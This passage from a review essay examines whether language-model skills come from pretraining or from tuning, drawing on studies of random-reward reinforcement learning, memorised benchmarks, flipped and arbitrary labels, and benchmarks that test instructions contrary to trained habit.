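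Comparing models at different stages of training gives a more mixed picture. With random weights, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K with any program. After pretraining, it reached 67.6%, but this took a program of about 5 million bits. After pretraining, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 needed a program of about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) to reach its best score of 58.4%. After its developers tuned it, it reached 82.8%, and programs longer than 10,000 bits barely helped.

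Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this to mean that pretraining makes good performance possible and later training makes it easy to reach. But the program's length doesn't count the tuned model's weights, so it leaves out anything the model learned during tuning. That tuning also included training data for GSM8K. The rise from 58.4% to 82.8% is therefore at least as good evidence that SmolLM3 learned something new during tuning as that tuning brought out an ability it already had.

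The measure does help with an older objection. Raghavendra and colleagues had found power-law gains with more examples, which seemed to contradict the hypothesis. The new definition allows for such gains, because a short program can earn the first points even if the last ones require a long one. Chen and colleagues had objected that retraining only a model's output layer fails to produce good reasoning, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that other programs are both shorter and better. However, they decline to say how short a program or how high a score the hypothesis requires, and without some limit, almost any curve is compatible with it. A short program can also make a deep change, as when an instruction of a few bytes to swap "positive" and "negative" reverses every answer.

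### Rewards from a coin flip

Reinforcement learning allows a harsher test, because researchers can remove all the information from the training signal. In the usual method for mathematics, a model writes several solutions to each problem, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the checker with a coin flip. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the coin flips or got worse.

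Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so Qwen must have had the ability already. Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to Qwen's habit of writing Python code in its solutions. Before training, it did this in 65% of them, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for those without. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to about 95%. Averaged over several kinds of reward, problems on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58% of the improvement.

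Making Qwen begin with "Let's solve this using Python" also raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, which helps explain why the effect depends on the model.

It is still odd that random rewards push a model in any direction. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates an explanation that Shao and colleagues had proposed. The training algorithm restrains any change that takes a word's probability above 1.2 times or below 0.8 times its old value. If the old probability is 0.5, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4, so they restrain increases and decreases equally. If it is 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit applies. Words that were already likely therefore tend to become even more likely. When Shao and colleagues turned the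 limits off, the results became erratic, with some runs improving and others getting worse.

### Had Qwen seen the test?

Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards mainly help Qwen recall problems it has memorised. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, both rates were 0%. They also found that part of the apparent gain came from formatting, because an unfamiliar chat layout had lowered Qwen's score before training.

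They then generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have memorised. Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model.

The recall test is strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500. If random rewards work by bringing out memorised answers, pretraining supplied a store of answers, not a general mapping. The arithmetic results are less decisive because the new task differs in other ways. Its answers are long decimals, and a model that had no better method to draw on would gain nothing from random rewards on a test it had never seen. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which simple recall can't explain. When they retold the problems as different stories, it stopped writing code. Perhaps it had memorised methods together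 with the kinds of problem they apply to.

Results on newer problems suggest that the useful part is small. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's pretraining, the weak and random rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, while correct rewards did clearly better. In the February 2026 version of their abstract, Shao and colleagues say that the large gains from random rewards on Qwen "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

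Another of their results has held up less well. Qwen had gained 24.1 points when they rewarded only answers that matched a wrong answer key. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked that key and found that 16.4% of its "wrong" answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in others the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. With the correct answers removed, Qwen trained on wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than Qwen trained on clean data, and no better than Qwen rewarded for putting any answer in a box. Zhu and Kang did not test coin-flip rewards, so the 21.4-point gain from those still needs an explanation.

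Their result seems to conflict with that of Ren and colleagues, since both trained models on the models' own mistakes. The difference is probably that Ren and colleagues' models had to produce correct answers that contradicted their own, whereas in reinforcement learning a model is rewarded only for answers it has reached itself. If it never reaches the correct one, all its solutions get the same reward, so it learns nothing from that problem and isn't harmed by it. The correct answers it does reach help it improve.

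Gupta and Joshi (2026), in their October survey *Checking the Checkers*, still list three competing explanations for the gains from random rewards: the limits on probability changes, memorised test problems, and the general strength of the model. Supporters of the model-strength explanation argue that the limits have too small an effect to account for the gains, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems that its researchers believe Qwen had not seen. It finds that under random rewards the limits mainly change how varied the model's output is. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours memorisation and locates layers of the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also happen if the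 model had really improved.

Most of this work compares models that differ in many ways. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead changed the earlier training of one model, Llama-3.2-3B. Its instruction-tuned version had not improved when 70% of the answers in the answer key were wrong. They pretrained the base model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked solutions with the reasoning written out. The resulting model improved with the same faulty key, and also with only eight training problems. When they left the reasoning out of the fine-tuning data, the extra pretraining was not enough for the model to learn from eight problems.

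This is better evidence than the comparisons between Qwen and Llama that the effect of weak training signals depends on what a model has already learned. But fine-tuning supplied a necessary part of the ability, so it did not come from pretraining alone.

### What would count against the view

The most direct test is to restrict untuned T5 to the permitted labels, which Kung and Peng did not do in their experiment. If no prompt then raised its score clearly above chance, it would be hard to attribute the tuned model's better score to pretraining.

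A defender could reply that nobody had found the right prompt, and sometimes this would be true. Qwen's score rose 15 points when someone made it begin its answers with a sentence about Python. To keep defenders from always giving this reply, researchers could set limits in advance, using Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure. They might say that a base model has a mapping if a program of under 10,000 bits brings it within two points of the tuned model's score on new problems. If tuned models regularly scored much higher than base models did with any program that short, that would count against the view.

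Some results already point that way. On the arithmetic expressions, Qwen trained with correct rewards did better on average than the best of 16 attempts by the untuned model. Zhu and Kang found that training on clean data increased the number of problems Qwen could solve within several attempts, while training on wrong answers reduced it. Sixteen attempts is not many, and Wu and colleagues suggest that Qwen was combining single steps it could already do, though learning to combine them reliably is still learning. Zhang and colleagues' string-rewriting networks are a clearer case because they had no pretraining, but their task was artificial.

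Researchers could learn more by pretraining two small models on the same text, but with anything resembling a chosen type of task removed from one model's copy, and then tuning both on other tasks. If pretraining supplies the mapping, only the model whose text included the chosen task should do well on it. If both do equally well, tuning must have taught them enough to work out the task from its description.

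## Whether tuned models follow instructions that go against habit

A model that merely associates praise with the word "positive" can be distinguished from one that follows instructions only when the instructions require a different answer. The simplest test is to reverse the labels, so that praise counts as "negative". A model that relies on its semantic prior (what it already expects the labels to mean) will still label praise "positive" instead of following the prompt.

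Suppose a model gets a share a of ordinary two-label items right and reverses its answer on a share f of them, whether or not the answer was right. Scored against the original labels, its accuracy is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f

If a is 80%, a model that ignores the reversal still scores 80%, one that always follows it scores 20%, and one that guesses scores 50%, so the test distinguishes all three.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

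Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, flipped the labels in the demonstrations. Their prompts had 16 demonstrations per label and no task description. With every label flipped, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, measured against the original labels. By the formula above, it reversed about 84% of its answers. Small models hardly changed theirs, much as Min and colleagues had found with random labels.

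Jerry Wei and colleagues then compared Google's PaLM base models with Flan-PaLM, their instruction-tuned versions. With all labels flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance, so tuning had made the models worse at following the flipped labels. But when the researchers replaced the labels with "Foo" and "Bar", the tuned models did better than the base models. The 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat its base model by 9.6 points and almost matched the 62-billion-parameter base model.

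Both results can hold because the model has two sources of evidence about the answer. Let d be the strength of the evidence from the demonstrations and m the strength of the evidence from the labels' ordinary meaning, both in log-odds. The log-odds of the answer that the demonstrations imply are then d + m with ordinary labels, d with meaningless labels and d − m with flipped ones. If tuning increases both d and m, but m by more, the probability of that answer could change as follows (the numbers are invented):

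| Labels | Before tuning (d = 1, m = 0.5) | After tuning (d = 1.5, m = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Meaningless | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Flipped | 0.62 | 0.38 |

This matches the researchers' conclusion that tuning strengthens models' learning of mappings, but strengthens their use of priors more. We should expect this if the tuning data nearly always use labels with their ordinary meanings, since models are then rarely penalised for relying on those meanings. But tuning doesn't always have this effect, because text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and followed flipped labels well.

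On this account, enough demonstrations should outweigh the prior. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model learned to flip sentiment labels, but only after many more demonstrations than it needed to adopt a persona. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with just over a billion parameters learned label-flipped tasks from demonstrations. The small models in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, however, matched flipped sentiment labels only about half the time.

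### Symbol tuning

If tuning strengthens the prior because the labels always make sense, training on labels that make no sense might weaken it. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried this on Flan-PaLM in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*. They removed the instructions from 22 classification datasets and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters from a set of about 30,000. To answer correctly, the model had to work out from the demonstrations which symbol went with which kind of input.

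They tested the models on eleven datasets from neither stage of tuning, using symbols that had not appeared in training. Each cell gives average accuracy before and after symbol tuning, and random guessing scores 42.4%:

| Prompt contains | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and ordinary labels | 63.9 → 57.6 | 74.3 → 75.5 | 82.2 → 84.4 |
| Ordinary labels only | 61.6 → 54.3 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 77.4 → 78.8 |
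| Instructions, arbitrary labels | 42.4 → 58.2 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 |
| Arbitrary labels only | 44.2 → 52.8 | 50.5 → 60.3 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

Before symbol tuning, every model did better with ordinary labels and no instructions than with instructions and arbitrary labels. Even with instructions and four demonstrations per label, the smallest model scored exactly at chance when the labels were arbitrary. This supports the suspicion that tuned models get much of their information about a task from the label names. Symbol tuning removed most of the difference, although it made the smallest model worse with ordinary labels.

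It also improved performance with flipped labels, by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion one and 34.0 for the largest, even though the training data contained no flipped labels. However, the models started far below chance and ended up, on average, about level with it. They mostly no longer defaulted to the ordinary labels, but they reliably followed the flipped ones on only some datasets. Flan-PaLM had never trained on these datasets, so its low starting scores can't come just from memorising the usual answers to the test data.

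### Reversals stated in words

An instruction can state a flip outright, so the model doesn't have to infer it from demonstrations. In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts that specified which word to output for each class, with no demonstrations. For a positive film review, the word might be "positive", an unrelated word such as "lake", or "negative". They used nine two-label datasets, with 100 examples for each pair of words.

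GPT-4 and ChatGPT did almost as well when the labels were unrelated words as when they were natural ones. When the original label names were swapped, both averaged about 50%, because they followed the instruction on some tasks and ignored it on others rather than guessing. On the film reviews, GPT-4 lost only 5 points and ChatGPT gained one. On SICK, an entailment dataset, they lost 99 and 96 points, so they must have given the ordinary label almost every time.

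Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt greatly improved the entailment scores. GPT-4 still averaged 24.3 points lower than with natural labels, but the improvement shows that it could use the instruction when it wrote out its reasoning first.

These are old models. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, ran a similar test on instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They asked for an incorrect option in multiple-choice questions, the opposite sentiment of a text, or twice the answer to a sum. For each model, they took the questions it got right under ordinary instructions and measured how often it gave the same answer under the reversed ones. On multiple choice the failure rates were:

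| Dataset | 0.8B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| School reading comprehension | 95.72% | 4.15% |
| School science, harder questions | 79.75% | 0.53% |
| Elementary science facts | 70.63% | 1.38% |

Each model's prediction was the permitted letter with the highest probability, so invalid answers can't explain the failures, and the models couldn't reason before answering. A model that picked letters at random would fail 25% of the time. To fail on only 0.53% of questions, the largest model had to identify the correct option and avoid it, which it can't have done by learning only that the answer is A, B, C or D.

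The 27-billion-parameter model was an exception to this trend on one set of arithmetic problems. It solved 97% of them under ordinary instructions, but when told to double the answer, it gave the undoubled answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did. Results for mid-sized models also depended heavily on the wording of the instruction.

### Option labels and training conventions

Models also have habits in how they format their answers. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* tested 20 instruction-tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters on MMLU, labelling the same options with letters, numbers or Roman numerals and asking for the label alone. Average accuracy was 63.06% with numbers, 42.16% with letters and 32.62% with Roman numerals. Scores for Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model differed by at most 1.2 points across the three label types, while the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 scored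 63.56% with numbers and zero with letters and Roman numerals.

Phi-3 got every lettered question wrong, although it knows many of the answers and guessing alone would score 25%, so poor choices can't explain the result. It was probably adding something to the letter, such as a full stop or the text of the option, and the scoring required an exact match. Adding to the letter breaks the instruction, but it isn't evidence that the model chose its answers by a shortcut. The researchers also compressed all the models to 4-bit precision, which could have made some of them less reliable.

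In another version of the test, the researchers deleted the text of the options and left only the labels. Picking labels at random should score 25%, but the models averaged 13.90% with letters and 12.97% with Roman numerals. The researchers took this to mean that the models couldn't follow a simple instruction. However, a question with four blank options is broken, and a sensible reply might point that out instead of choosing a label.

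*Inverse IFEval* (2025) rewards exactly that kind of reply. One of its eight categories contains flawed questions, such as a sum whose answer is 1,520 with the options 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519, and the model must point out the problem. The other categories mostly ask a model to break a convention of its training data, for example by writing code without comments, making a set number of spelling mistakes, or answering exactly five of ten easy questions correctly. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and language models do the marking. These are some of the English scores:

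| Model | Overall | Flawed questions | Code without comments | Deliberate errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 75.66 | 56.67 | 82.93 | 78.85 |
| GPT-5-high | 73.72 | 60.00 | 83.74 | 75.27 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 54.22 | 5.93 | 79.67 | 58.42 |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct version | 40.28 | 34.81 | 85.37 | 21.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.42 | 17.78 | 71.95 | 0.00 |

The instruct version of Qwen3 ranked fifth on IFEval, an older test of conventional instructions, but fifteenth on this test, so how well a model follows familiar requests is a poor guide to how well it follows unusual ones. The researchers attribute such failures to "cognitive inertia" from fine-tuning and find that models do better when they reason before answering.

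Inertia doesn't explain all of the pattern. A model asked to get exactly five of ten questions wrong may fail for lack of planning, because if it writes its answer straight away, it has to keep count as it goes. The reasoning version of Qwen3 scored 58.42 on deliberate errors in English but 94.62 in Chinese, a surprisingly large gap for the same kind of request. It was also much worse than the instruct version at spotting flawed questions. Perhaps reasoning helps a model carry out a request as written, which is the wrong thing to do when the request contains a mistake.

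### Sentence patterns and familiar words

Some habits concern the wording of the request. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether models use sentence structure as a cue to subject matter. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, where each subject, such as countries or genres, always had its own sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They then tested the models on facts written in the usual sequence and in one from a different subject.

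The 13-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model got 94% right when a sentence used its subject's usual grammatical pattern and 40% when it used another subject's. This gap is not clear evidence of a shortcut, because the researchers had deliberately made the wording neutral. In a typical sentence, one thing had a fundamental association with another, and the wording didn't indicate whether the missing word was a country or a genre. The grammatical pattern was therefore the best clue to what kind of word was missing, and a model that used it had learned something useful about the training data.

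When Shaib and colleagues kept the usual sentence pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. It had learned to complete the pattern largely regardless of what the sentence now meant. With random words in the same pattern, the figure fell to 13%, so the pattern alone wasn't enough to produce the answer reliably.

The paper also reports the effect in existing models. On a sentiment task, GPT-4o scored 69% on reworded prompts with familiar sentence patterns and 36% on those with unfamiliar ones. But the researchers couldn't see GPT-4o's training data, so they counted a pattern as familiar for a given item if the model had already answered that item correctly with it. A model that answers correctly with one wording will usually answer correctly with a close synonym, so we should expect a gap even if sentence structure plays no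 role.

Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Superfluous Instruction*, avoided unknown training data by using models tuned on FLAN, a public set of instruction templates. They added a harmless phrase to the instruction, asking the model to answer "without generating unrelated text", then replaced "text" with nouns common in the templates. The 20-billion-parameter FLAN-UL2 scored 53.1% on MMLU with the standard instruction. Using "questions" lowered its score by 35.1 points, while "answers" lowered it by only 1.2. The resulting 18% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model must often have stopped giving valid answers. It's hard to tell whether the words' link to other tasks was the cause without a comparison to nouns that never occur in the templates, such as "bridges". The 3-billion-parameter model lost little on MMLU, so larger models aren't always less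 affected.

### Results from 2026

In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) described penalty shootouts with changed rules, such as scoring by missing the net, and asked models who won. Each team took five shots, with hits and misses equally likely. A model that ignored the reversed scoring would be right only when the teams tied, which happens about 25% of the time. Models without special training in reasoning averaged around 90% across the different sets of rules, and the two reasoning models scored 100%. These models, from 2024 and 2025, could already apply a simple rule that contradicts the usual rules of football.

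*MultiVerse* (2026), published in November, includes the much newer GPT-6 Astra. It took tasks for AI agents that a reference model could already solve and added instructions to depart from that model's default behavior. Across all models, violations were most common for instructions about what to say and how to format it, when to ask for clarification, and which procedures to follow. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest violation rate on clarification, at 1.1%. The tasks with several turns were a demanding test because annotators had kept adding instructions until the reference model failed.

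The best current models can therefore follow many instructions that go against habit, at least when the instructions are clear. Instruction tuning on correct examples may not have been enough to teach them this, because their developers also use reinforcement learning and far more varied data than Kung and Peng had. The published tests don't separate the effects of these methods.

### Training on a stated rule

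Instructions can also conflict with habit during training, when a model is about to learn the wrong rule from ambiguous examples. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a clear case of this in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. Each of 200 training examples gave two numbers and an answer, such as 8 and 12 with the answer 10. The answer was always both the first number plus two and the second number minus two. On a test item with 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3.

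After ordinary fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 followed the first rule on 65.3% of test items and the second on 34.7%. Adding a sentence to every training prompt to say which number to use hardly helped. On test prompts without that sentence, the model followed the rule stated in training 54.2% of the time when it was the first and 51.6% when it was the second. This is probably because both rules already gave the correct target on every training example, so the model could ignore the sentence and still answer correctly. Instruction tuning has the same weakness whenever a shortcut fits all the training answers.

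Gao and colleagues therefore changed the loss. For each example, they computed the loss on the correct answer three times: with the original prompt (L₀), with a statement of the intended rule added (L₊), and with a statement of the misleading rule added (L₋). They minimised

L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

where λ and γ are positive weights. The minus sign means that training makes the answer less likely when the prompt states the misleading rule, so the statement now affects the loss. The model then followed the intended rule on 96.3% of test items when it was the first and on all of them when it was the second. Using the same three prompts but adding all the losses gave only 60.0% and 84.2%, so the minus sign matters.

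The method uses a sentence to choose which of two rules the model keeps. It doesn't teach the model to obey whichever rule a user states. On the training examples, the misleading rule also gives the correct answer, and the loss penalises the model for giving that answer.

The gains were smaller on more realistic tasks. In one, the model diagnosed patients from written cases that included an early suggestion, which was usually right in training but misleading in the test. Accuracy was 37.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, 43.7% with the warning in the training prompts and 45.2% with the new loss. Without the misleading suggestions, the model trained with the new loss scored 68.2%, so it still relied heavily on them. In a test of entailment shortcuts, the new loss raised Llama's accuracy on the items designed to mislead from 39.2% to 47.5%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

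### What a failure can mean

When a model gives its usual answer to a reversed request, it may be using a shortcut that ignores the instruction, or it may have taken the instruction into account but given more weight to its prior. If GPT-4 had ignored instructions about labels altogether, it would also have failed with the meaningless labels "lake" and "river". It did well with those, and it reversed sentiment labels successfully, so a strong prior better explains its failures on entailment. There is no such comparison for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, which gave the correct option 96% of the time when asked for a wrong one, so either explanation could be right.

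Answer probabilities would help here, as they did with random labels in demonstrations. If the reversed instruction makes the usual answer much less likely, the instruction had an effect even if the model still gets that item wrong. If the probability hardly changes, the model is more likely to be using a shortcut.

A third possibility is that the request was ambiguous. An instruction to output "contradiction" when one sentence entails another looks like a typing error, and someone who quietly corrected it would fail the test. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026), which redefines logical operators within the prompt, notes that models often add unstated assumptions instead of saying that information is missing. Researchers could check for this by stating in the prompt that the reversal is deliberate, and by giving the same prompts to people, as Webson and colleagues did with misleading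 entailment prompts.

The remedy depends on why the model didn't follow the instruction. Rewording the request may be enough if it was ambiguous, and more demonstrations or time to reason may overcome a strong prior. A model that has learned to ignore the instruction probably needs training data in which ignoring it leads to wrong answers.
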